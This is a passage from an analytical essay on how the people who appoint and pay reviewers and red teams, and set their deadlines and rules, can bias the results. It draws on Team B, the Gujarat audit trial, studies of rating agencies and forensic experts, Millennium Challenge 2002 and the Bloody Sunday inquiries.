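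The Boston Globe described the exercise on 20 October 1976, before the team had finished, and the New York Times put it on the front page on 26 December. The committee could not establish who had leaked the details, but found that they had appeared in "garbled and one-sided form". Hart called it a pro-Team B leak. Wallop objected that the committee was insinuating this without evidence, and Pipes pointed out that the newspaper comment he collected was almost uniformly hostile to his team. The leaks did harm regardless of who made them, because the public got an argument about a secret report that it could not read.

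### The senators disagree

Hart went further than his colleagues and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to produce a bleaker estimate. He added that the agencies did not need outsiders to supply dissent. They already had the right to dissent from the estimates and often used it, and the Defense Department had more people on Team A in 1976 than either the CIA or the State Department.

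In separate views attached to the report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that the complaint about one-sidedness missed the purpose of the exercise. He took that purpose to be finding out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so he thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the estimators. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. He saw competitive analysis as a way to sharpen the issues and force consensus-seeking committees to face the difficulties in their own arguments. He also warned that people who dislike a panel's findings, including the officials it has criticised, will always call it "unrepresentative" or "biased".

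Moynihan is right that a team of people who agree with the estimators would be a poor challenge to them. But some experts might have thought the agencies too alarmed, and the panel was built to argue only that they were not alarmed enough. His example from 1962 works because by then everyone knew which way the estimates had been wrong, which was still in question in 1976. As for his warning, the committee's complaint did not depend on disliking the findings, since anyone could have looked up the members' opinions before they started.

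Wallop attacked the committee's whole method. He wrote that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so it is "logically impossible" to judge opposing arguments without asking which is true. In his account, the agencies' picture of Soviet programmes had seemed out of touch with reality for ten years. They had said that the Soviets would not try to match the American missile force, then that they would not exceed it by much, and then that they would not seek the ability to win a nuclear war. Officials who disagreed could record their dissent only in "little footnotes". He argued that if Team B had a definite thrust, the gap between those estimates and the actual buildup required one.

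Wallop is right that a well-designed review is not worth much if it is wrong. But a one-sided panel can be right and still, like the captured ferry review, give outsiders almost no reason to believe it. Whether Team B was accurate is a separate question from whether its design allowed it to report the opposite. The committee answered only the question about design, and Wallop's question about accuracy could not be answered until the evidence was available.

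### Who was right

Team B did badly on the weapons. Its report is now largely declassified, and Garthoff concludes that virtually all of its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. He worked on these questions in government and strongly disliked the exercise, so his wording should be treated with some caution, but many of Team B's forecasts are easy to check.

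| What Team B argued in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile defence against missiles | It did not |
| The agencies were wrong to expect only a small force of SS-16 mobile missiles | It deployed none |
| The needs of the civilian economy were not restraining Soviet strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

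Team B also treated a lack of evidence as ominous. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union could detect submarines without using sound, which could as easily have been reassuring. If a panel takes both the presence and the absence of evidence as signs of danger, it cannot conclude that the danger is small.

The official estimates were wrong too. In a secret review of April 1989, the CIA found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces. In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would replace over 90% of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60%. The agencies were more accurate on some other measures, such as the number of launchers, which arms control agreements had limited. But from 1978 to 1985, according to Garthoff, even the low end of their range for Soviet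 warheads was above the true number.

The board's complaint that the estimates were too low fitted the 1960s. By 1976 the agencies were already overstating the pace of modernisation, and the board's remedy was a panel that would push their estimates higher still. Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defence under Ronald Reagan, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* that the CIA's estimate was indeed flawed, but "in the other direction". A panel that included people who suspected exaggeration might also have missed the error, but someone on it would have been looking for it.

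Team B mainly studied Soviet intentions, on which the evidence is less decisive. Pipes maintained in 1986 that the agencies had been "mirror-imaging", attributing American motives to Soviet leaders. He also maintained that those leaders saw nuclear weapons as a means to victory. His criticism of the agencies' method had some merit. Garthoff himself thinks that analysts in the 1960s wrongly assumed the Soviets would be content with a smaller force than the American one. Stoertz agreed that later estimates were better because they paid more attention to Soviet military doctrine, and he gave the outside panels some of the credit.

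Pipes also cited the panel's influence as vindication, writing that President Carter's officials moved towards its view of Soviet strategy and that Reagan built his defence policy on it. But nearly thirty of Reagan's early appointees belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that Nitze had helped to found and on whose executive committee Pipes sat. Their appointment shows that the panel's view had won politically, which doesn't establish that it was true.

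When Stoertz suggested that Soviet behaviour since 1977 had cast doubt on the theory, Pipes answered that Soviet writers had stopped boasting about victory largely because Team B had made them see the harm it did. He may have been right, but he was counting both the boasts and their absence in his favour. Garthoff says there is still no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win, though he accepts that nobody can fully settle the matter. History News Network describes a study, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, which found that Americans had exaggerated Soviet aggressive intentions and missed how far the defence industry, rather than the high command, was driving the buildup in numbers. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded about the industry's role.

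### Was it only politics?

In the usual telling, Ford allowed the exercise to appease Republicans who opposed détente, while he faced a strong challenge from the right of his party. Giordana Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, which draws on a wide range of archives, shows that officials had been complaining about the estimates since the mid-1960s, especially about the agencies' habit of smoothing their disagreements into a consensus. In 1966 a State Department planner proposed a "Wise Man's Group" of inside and outside experts to reconsider Soviet intentions. A White House aide dismissed it as "another Gaither panel", a reference to a 1957 panel that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear capabilities. In 1973 Colby abolished the office that drafted the estimates, partly to make room for dissent.

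Her account makes it hard to see Team B as just an election-year stunt, and she finds that it had a lasting effect on how the agencies thought about method. She still calls its output biased. Both can be true, because a sponsor with a real and long-standing complaint can appoint a one-sided panel to deal with it.

Team B also still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the report and argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments, including the habit of looking at each of an adversary's weapons programmes in isolation.

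### When a one-sided panel is useful

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that outside reviews continue, but with "broadly representative" groups rather than panels with a single perspective, "whether 'hard' or 'soft'". Moynihan's objection still has force against this recommendation. If 30% of experts hold a view, a random panel of nine will contain at most one of them about 20% of the time. Even when it contains three, the other six can outvote them. A representative panel will tend to report what most experts already think, which the sponsor could probably have found out without a review. If the sponsor wants to hear the best case for a minority view, it makes sense to ask people who believe it.

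If a red team is asked to argue for one side, its readers need to know that. Pipes had asked CIA officials whether his team should judge between the competing views or argue for one, and they told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. A note at the front of the report described it as part of an experiment in competitive analysis and the views in it as the authors' own, so the few people cleared to read it had been warned. But the New York Times ran the headline "New CIA Estimate Finds Soviet Seeks Superiority in Arms", which made the team's argument look like a finding by the agency it attacked.

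The panel also needs an opponent who argues as hard for the other side. Team B was instead set against the official estimate, a compromise among agencies that included the military services. The committee complained that the exercise had miscast these agencies as "doves". Suppose a balanced group of analysts puts a rival's force at 100 missiles, and a panel of pessimists argues for 150. An official who splits the difference will settle on 125 and consider it moderate. If a panel of optimists had also argued for 50, the midpoint would have stayed at 100.

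Wallop called for separate, competitive teams, "each making the best possible case" for what the evidence seemed to indicate. The 1976 exercise had only one such team on Soviet objectives. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

The committee's rule is better when a panel's conclusion will stand as the answer and nobody has been appointed to argue against it. American law requires many federal advisory committees to be balanced for much the same reason. The distinction matters for the 1998 committee on the ballistic missile threat, led by Donald Rumsfeld, which the Defense Science Board used as its example of a devil's advocate. Korb, in the Los Angeles Times, counts it among Team B's descendants and says Republicans in Congress demanded it after the agencies had concluded that no rogue state could threaten the United States with an intercontinental missile for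 at least 15 years. A devil's advocate may be worth hearing even if its sponsor wanted a particular answer, as long as nobody takes its conclusion as the final judgment.

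## Who appoints and pays the reviewer: evidence from a randomised trial

The 1976 Team B case cannot show how much the choice of panel changed the answer, because nobody can rerun it with a different panel. Team B's members also had little reason to please anyone to win the next contract, whereas many paid reviewers hope the sponsor will hire them again. The best evidence on that motive comes from a trial of pollution audits at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who appointed and paid the auditors at randomly chosen plants, then had other people repeat some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported truthfully.

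### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid a certified audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, for about a day each time, and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes. They reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

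The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Audit prices were also evidence that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost an auditor roughly 40,000.

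### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them in the ordinary system and put 233, chosen at random, into a reformed one with four new features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
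- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

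Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges re-check a sample of plants in the ordinary system to measure how honest the audits were. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from a re-check, but the differences should go in both directions.

Auditors in the ordinary system mostly erred by under-reporting pollution. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

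The re-checks did not show the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit. They would have shown it if the cluster had an innocent cause, which might be that plants cleaned up exactly as much as the law required or that officials had set the limit to suit them. The re-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a narrow pass than to document a very low reading.

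| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some auditors were still making up favourable numbers.

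In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reform, so better auditors do not explain the change. A firm's reputation would have been a poor guide to its audits, because the same firm's honesty depended on who had hired it.

### Cleaner plants, up to a point

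Roughly six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28% and applies it to both air and water. In the paper, however, the fall came almost entirely from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group also make the average effect larger. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

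The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, but the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator was most likely to punish them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest reports changed behaviour where someone was likely to act on them, and the airport-security red team lacked anyone likely to act on its reports before 2001.

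### Which part of the reform did the work

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the trial does not show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, re-checks or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient.

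There is some evidence on two parts of the reform, the bonus and the re-checks. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports in the ordinary group stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the ordinary system also seemed to become more accurate after a re-check at one of their plants, though this evidence is tentative. The researchers could rule out the possibility that extra money alone made auditors more honest, because audit firms working in both systems had that money in both.

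That leaves open whether changing the appointment alone would help. A 2011 reform in Italy provides a closer test. Before it, Italian towns chose the accountants who audited their budgets, and reappointed 57% of them. The government then introduced selection by random draw in each town when its current auditor's term expired, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with those that switched late.

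Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the reappointment rate for auditors fell to 1%, while towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. The effects were larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still have hoped for a second. She treats this difference as only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient.

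Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses *fell*. They took this to mean that the new auditors had stopped towns from making their accounts look better than they were. To check, they compared the first digits of the figures with the pattern that unmanipulated numbers tend to follow. They found no effect on this measure of manipulation nationwide, but found one in the Centre and South.

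So opposite results, better finances in one study and worse finances in the other, are treated as a success for random appointment. The samples and measures differ, and a strict auditor could plausibly both expose bad accounts and press a mayor to collect more tax. But without something like the Gujarat re-checks, it is hard to tell which of these happened. The towns seem to have valued the power to appoint. According to Vannutelli, large ones won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee in December 2019.

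### Shading without instruction

In the ordinary system, auditors knew that plants could replace them and that a reputation for leniency would bring in work, so a plant manager did not have to ask for a false report.

This pressure can corrupt a market even if no auditor ever changes behaviour. For example, a market might have ten strict auditors and ten lenient ones, with the rule-breaking plants divided equally between them. Each year, every rule-breaking plant that gets a bad report picks a new auditor at random from the twenty. After one year, a quarter of the rule-breaking plants have a strict auditor, and after three years only about 6% do. In Gujarat, auditors did change their behaviour, since the same firms reported differently depending on the system they worked under.

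Some of them must have known their numbers were false, but people who give opinions can be biased without knowing it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. A bonus for accuracy may therefore work better against people who knowingly distort a measurement than against people who are biased without knowing it.

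Professionals also tend to favour the side that hires them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, and led some to think they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The effect was clearer on the less standardised of the two scoring tools, which left more room for judgement.

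Reviewers may also select their sponsors. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty more strongly than their colleagues did. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence.

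A more recent experiment gives a weaker result. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people trained in assessing witnesses to evaluate a deliberately ambiguous case with no right answer. Each was hired by letter, from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Overall ratings of the witness did not differ significantly between the three groups. The groups did stress different evidence, but that difference only just passed the usual statistical threshold, and the letters had also argued each side's position. Half the participants used a structured method, designed for intelligence analysts, of scoring each piece of evidence against rival explanations, but this made no significant difference.

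### Shopping and reputation

A sponsor who can choose among reviewers may get the conclusion it wants even if none of them is biased. Suppose three honest credit-rating agencies each have an independent 40% chance of giving a borderline bond a good rating. A company assigned one agency at random gets a good rating 40% of the time. If it can sound out all three and use the most favourable rating, it gets a good one 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

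Kronlund (2010), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found signs of this in the corporate bond market. Agencies differ in how favourably they view a given company, and new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that viewed the issuer more favourably, especially if the bond had only one rating or was complex and hard to rate. Bonds with flattering ratings were more likely to default later, though investors made some allowance for the bias.

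Reputation can restrain a reviewer whom the client pays. If a credit rating agency delays a downgrade to protect a client, investors will often anticipate it, and the bond's price will fall before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison (2004) used this idea to examine about 2,000 rating changes in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. They concluded that the agencies' concern for their reputations outweighed their conflicts of interest.

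That restraint seems to weaken when more money is at stake. Some loans become more expensive if the borrower's rating drops. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a company with such a loan when the downgrade would raise its borrowing costs. The effect was stronger for the agency's most profitable clients. The two findings can both be true if agencies generally protect their reputations but make exceptions for the clients who matter most.

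### What carries over to a strategic red team

Governments have adopted the Gujarat reform, but sometimes only in part. According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, using software to make the draw so that neither auditors nor officials could choose. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random selection. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules still need a pooled fund so that companies do not pay their auditors directly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses the trial to argue that AI companies should ideally not select or pay their own auditors, because auditors who need good relations with those companies have a similar reason to be lenient.

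A strategic red team could also have members drawn from a list and paid from a central fund. The re-checks and the bonus would be much harder to copy, because an engineering college can measure a plant's waste water again a week later, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a military plan is wise. Even Team B's forecast of Soviet bombers took eight years to check. A second red team with the same papers could show that experts disagree, but not who is right. Reputation is also a weaker restraint on red teams than on bond raters, because a bond eventually defaults or is repaid, while a red team's advice may never be clearly tested.

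The problem therefore probably carries over to red teams better than the full remedy does. The forensic experiments suggest that reviewers still favour whoever hired them when the answer is a matter of judgement, and that more room for judgement may make this worse. The 80% figure does not carry over, because audits in Gujarat were selling for less than they cost to carry out before the trial, and a retired judge who does not need the fee is in a different position.

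Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified reviewers. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms doing the same routine measurements. For a new weapon, there may be only a handful of experts, several of whom helped design it.

Finally, whoever appoints and pays the reviewers must not want a particular answer. In Gujarat the plants wanted clean reports, but neither the researchers nor the software that later made the draw had a stake in any plant's result. The board behind Team B did want a particular answer.

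## How deadlines, access and rules of play limit what is found

Reviewers drawn by lot and paid from a neutral fund will still miss things if they have too little time. If a plan has one serious flaw, and a red team has a 5% chance of finding it on each day of work, the chance of missing it for n days is 0.95ⁿ. The team would then have a 23% chance of finding the flaw in five days and a 95% chance in sixty. Canada's task force on AI strategy had 30 days, or about 21 working days, which would give it a 66% chance under the same assumptions.

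A short deadline mainly makes a red team more likely to miss flaws that are hard to find. If the team has a 30% chance each day of finding an obvious flaw, it has an 83% chance of finding it within five days. If it has a 1% chance each day of finding an obscure flaw, its chance over the same five days is only 5%. Its report could therefore contain many valid criticisms and still miss the worst problem.

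A clean report is also weaker evidence when the deadline is short. An outsider might start out 50% sure that the plan has a flaw that the red team would have a 5% chance of finding each day. The outsider should still be 44% sure after a five-day review finds nothing, but only about 4% sure after a sixty-day review finds nothing.

This arithmetic treats every day as equally productive. Five days may yield less than it suggests, because the team spends the first days reading and requesting documents. But they may also yield more, because a good team looks in the most likely places first and a sponsor in a hurry can hire more people. Twelve reviewers working for five days can do roughly the work of one reviewer working for sixty, provided they aren't all waiting for the same document.

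Access affects the chance of finding a problem on any given day. The invented ferry company gave its sailors two weeks in June and no incident log, so on each day they had almost no chance of learning about the winter engine fires. Extending the review to the end of August would hardly have helped them.

### Stopping while the evidence looks good

A sponsor can also leave the end date open and stop once it likes the evidence. Brocas and Carrillo worked out how much this power is worth in *Influence through ignorance* (2007) and an earlier working paper, *A Theory of Influence* (2005). In their model, one person decides how much evidence to collect and a second then makes a decision. Evidence is free to collect and both see each piece as it arrives, so the first person cannot hide or distort anything and can only continue or stop. One example is a hiring committee chair, who may ask for another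 reference letter or call the vote.

In the earlier example, a company board starts at 30% confidence and approves at 50%, and the sponsor wants approval whatever the facts. In this version, each day of the review produces one piece of evidence, which points to the correct conclusion 70% of the time.

The first day's evidence is favourable 42% of the time. When it is, the board's confidence rises to exactly 50% and the sponsor ends the review. Otherwise, confidence drops to about 16% and the sponsor keeps adding days until favourable days outnumber unfavourable ones by one. The sponsor gets its approval within three days 51% of the time, within five days 55% of the time, and with no time limit 60% of the time.

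The 60% is made up of all the safe plans and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. A safe plan always passes eventually, because most of its days are favourable. An unsafe plan passes when it has a lucky run and the sponsor stops testing there. The best slanted test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model gives a sponsor the same odds, but here each day's test is fair.

By Brocas and Carrillo's general formula, confidence that starts at p has a (p − L)/(H − L) chance of reaching a higher level H before a lower level L. A sponsor who never gives up sets L at practically zero, so if p is 0.3 and H is 0.5, the chance is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

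The board cannot protect itself by being suspicious, because the sponsor has seen nothing that the board hasn't. When a sponsor does withhold a document, readers can guess that it contains bad news.

Fixing the review's length in advance helps. If the review had to run for exactly three days, the board would approve 39% of plans, compared with 51% if the sponsor could end it sooner. If a fixed review ran for months, the board would be almost certain about each plan and would approve about 30%.

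Being able to investigate for itself also protects the board. Suppose it could learn the truth at a cost equal to a fifth of what a correct decision is worth to it. It would then investigate whenever it was less than 80% sure, so the sponsor would have to keep collecting evidence until the board's confidence reached 80%, which would happen 37.5% of the time. Brocas and Carrillo show that the sponsor's advantage disappears as the board's cost of investigating falls to zero. They leave open how much influence people actually gain this way, calling it an empirical issue. Real evidence also costs money, and a real sponsor can only guess how confident its board is.

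### Millennium Challenge 2002

When a red team plays an enemy, the sponsor also decides which moves the enemy may make. The US military held the Millennium Challenge war game in July and August 2002, partly in computer simulation and partly with live troops. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the game involved more than 13,500 service members and assessed "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for fighting wars later that decade. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, puts the cost at $250 million.

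Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, led the Red force, playing a rogue commander in a scenario set in an imaginary Gulf country in 2007. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), says he attacked first because the American side, Blue, had ignored his offers to talk and sent him demands that expired on 27 July, and because a second group of its amphibious ships came through the straits that morning. He struck the fleet with aircraft, ships and missiles. To keep Blue from listening in, he had used couriers for his most sensitive messages and lamps to signal pilots from control towers. The National Security Archive says the attack, launched partly from commercial ships, defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes.

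The control group that ran the game then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer who had assessed the missile hits judged the losses far heavier. Van Riper reports that the control group reached its figure by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

His report lists many other limits on Red, including these:

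- For 17 days before play began, American ships moved into the Gulf while the control group barred Red from laying mines or firing on them.
- Red could not start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The rules for those hours changed twice, and by 29 July they stated that Red would not initiate land combat "but Blue may".
- From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to his chief of staff. Staff messages describe switching on Red's air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them and open a corridor for its landings.
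- The director refused to let Red use chemical weapons.
- When Blue could not muster enough force to take four islands, the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender.
- Blue could not find the Red commander, so the control group scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a Pentagon press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He described the event as mainly an experiment, but built around an exercise because commanders did not want to waste thousands of troops' training time. He had the large transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war his forces would have waited for a chemical attack to disperse or landed somewhere else, but in the game they could do neither. He thought Van Riper had judged an experiment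 as if it were an exercise, and he denied that anyone had settled the outcome beforehand.

He also attributed the sinking of the fleet to how the exercise was run. The live ships had to keep to training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved their computer counterparts to match, which put the fleet within easy reach of Red. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defences, which had kept firing at civilian traffic. If he is right, the sinking is poor evidence that a real fleet would have been lost.

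But faulty simulation also favoured Blue. Blue fired 117 interceptors at Red's missiles, but it could have had at most 50, even if the first capable ones had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of Blue's missile defences.

Restoring a sunk fleet to the game does not by itself show that the game was rigged. If the game had ended on its fourth day, the troops would have gone home untrained and the planners would have learned little about their new tools. Kernan said that for one forced raid he cared less about who won than about whether the staff could plan it quickly, and a scripted enemy is enough to test that. A thinking opponent was also unnecessary for testing a mobile command post that let a general talk to more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft.

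A game with a scripted enemy cannot show whether rapid decisive operations would beat an enemy who adapts. After 29 July the game could therefore produce no finding on that question, and the control group largely set aside the one it had produced before then. The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but did not include rejecting it. Kernan did hold back two of the four main ideas under test because they needed more work, but the plan allowed for that conclusion.

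The Defense Science Board concluded in 2003 that the event had been "more demonstration than experiment", orchestrated in a way that ruled out free play. The Board introduces this conclusion with Van Riper's own complaints, so the conclusion may not be fully independent of him. His report is more discriminating than a losing player's grievance, though, because he rated each restriction by how much it would distort the assessment and called several minor, including the lack of independent reporters in the simulated news. Representatives of Joint Forces Command told the Board that red teams should start earlier, before an organisation has committed so much money to a concept that careers depend on it.

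### Two inquiries into Bloody Sunday

On 30 January 1972 British soldiers shot dead thirteen civilians during a civil rights march in Londonderry, Northern Ireland, and wounded about as many more. The government asked Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice of England, to hold an inquiry. He accepted the next day and signed his report ten weeks later. In 1998 Parliament set up a second inquiry under Lord Saville, another senior judge, which reported in 2010.

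Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010) note in *Report of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* that their terms of reference differed from Widgery's only in twelve added words about taking account of new information. But the judges read those terms very differently. Widgery (1972), in *Report of the Tribunal appointed to inquire into the events on Sunday*, stressed how narrow his inquiry was and wrote that its value depended largely on speed. He confined it to a few streets and to the time between the first violence on the march and the last of the shooting, although he also heard the officers who had planned the operation. Saville's panel thought it impossible to understand the day without studying the months before it.

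| | Widgery | Saville |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 weeks | 12 years |
| Days of hearings | 20 | about 434 |
| Witnesses heard | 114 | 921 |
| Length of report | 60 pages | more than 5,000 pages |

The figures for Saville's witnesses and pages come from the Museum of Free Derry's *The Second Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, the number of sitting days from Robins (2010), and the length of Widgery's report from BBC News' *Saville's Bloody Sunday legacy*.

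In his haste, Widgery left out evidence. The Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association had collected many statements from local people, but they reached him late, and he used them only where they added something new. He thought it unnecessary to hear the wounded who were still in hospital. According to an account published by CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict, his tribunal also never visited any of the shooting scenes and commissioned no engineers' reports on them.

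Lord Widgery concluded that the soldiers would probably not have opened fire if nobody had fired at them first, and that their accounts were generally truthful. He did not find it proved that any of the dead or wounded had been handling a weapon when shot, but he reported a "strong suspicion" that some had done so earlier that afternoon. The Saville panel's *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* blamed the deaths and injuries on soldiers whose firing was unjustifiable, and found that many of them had knowingly given false accounts.

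Widgery and Saville's panel reached very different conclusions about the killing of Kevin McElhinney, aged 17. He was crawling away from the soldiers when one of them shot him from behind. Widgery thought that Sergeant K had probably fired the shot. The sergeant said he had seen a crawling man with a rifle, and his evidence "much impressed" Widgery. Saville's panel concluded that one of two privates had fired, probably on orders, and that nobody involved could have been satisfied that he had identified a gunman.

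More time does not explain all of this. Widgery already had evidence that should have made him doubt the soldiers. Soldier H claimed to have fired 19 shots at a gunman in a window, but Widgery accepted from photographs and other evidence that no bullet had gone through the window. He also found that four men in the same courtyard had probably been shot without justification. Yet the soldiers' confident manner impressed him so much that he believed nearly all of them, and another month of hearings might not have changed his mind.

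The longer inquiry did not reverse every finding. Both inquiries found that Gerald Donaghey, one of the dead, probably had nail bombs in his pockets, though Saville's panel was sure that he was running away when a soldier shot him and that the bombs were not the reason. Both also accepted the decision to stop the march from reaching the city centre.

The Widgery and Saville inquiries differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the deadline. Widgery sat alone, while Saville sat with judges from Canada and Australia. The Museum of Free Derry's *The Widgery Tribunal* quotes a secret memo in which Edward Heath, the Prime Minister, reminded Widgery that Britain was fighting "a propaganda war" as well as a military one. By 1998 Tony Blair's government was negotiating a peace settlement, and according to BBC News' *Initial Bloody Sunday inquiry labelled 'whitewash'*, many people saw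 the new inquiry as a concession to the republican party Sinn Féin. Saville also had 26 years' worth of new material. But Blair did tell Parliament that the timetable had kept Widgery from considering all the evidence that might have been available.

### The case for a short deadline

Late advice may be useless. If the ferry company's new roster starts in 20 days and a red team has a 5% chance of finding its flaw each day, a team that reports on day 20 has a 64% chance of having found the flaw in time to stop it. A team that reports on day 60 has a 95% chance of having found it, but the roster will already have been in use for 40 days. The Defense Science Board wanted red teams to be accountable for being timely, and complained that organisations too often call one in after major problems have appeared or after they have spent too much to turn back easily. It also warned that using a red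 team too early and too forcefully can kill a promising idea.

Widgery had a reason to report quickly. British soldiers were still patrolling Northern Ireland under the Yellow Card, which told them when they could open fire. He concluded that the card was satisfactory, but if he had found it dangerous, the army could have changed it in the spring of 1972. Saville's report came in 2010, too late to help the people affected at the time.

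A long inquiry can also delay an answer until it matters less. While it runs, a government can decline to comment, and the people the inquiry concerns may leave office. The Senate's review of officials' statements on Iraq came out five years after the invasion, too late to inform voters in the 2004 presidential election. Saville's inquiry cost £191 million, and Robins reports that Ken Clarke, the justice minister, called it "ludicrously out-of-hand". Michael Mansfield, a barrister for some of the families, said it had absolutely been worth it.

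A sponsor who fears a finding might therefore want either a very short review or a very long one, so the length alone is weak evidence of motive. Better evidence is who can move the end date once findings start coming in, and whether something outside the sponsor's control explains the limit. Kernan had the transport aircraft for 36 hours because other commanders needed them for real operations. The ban on chemical weapons is less well explained, because the reasons given for it kept changing. Van Riper first heard that such an attack did not fit his character's personality, and his staff later heard that the exercise was not classified highly enough for Blue's response.

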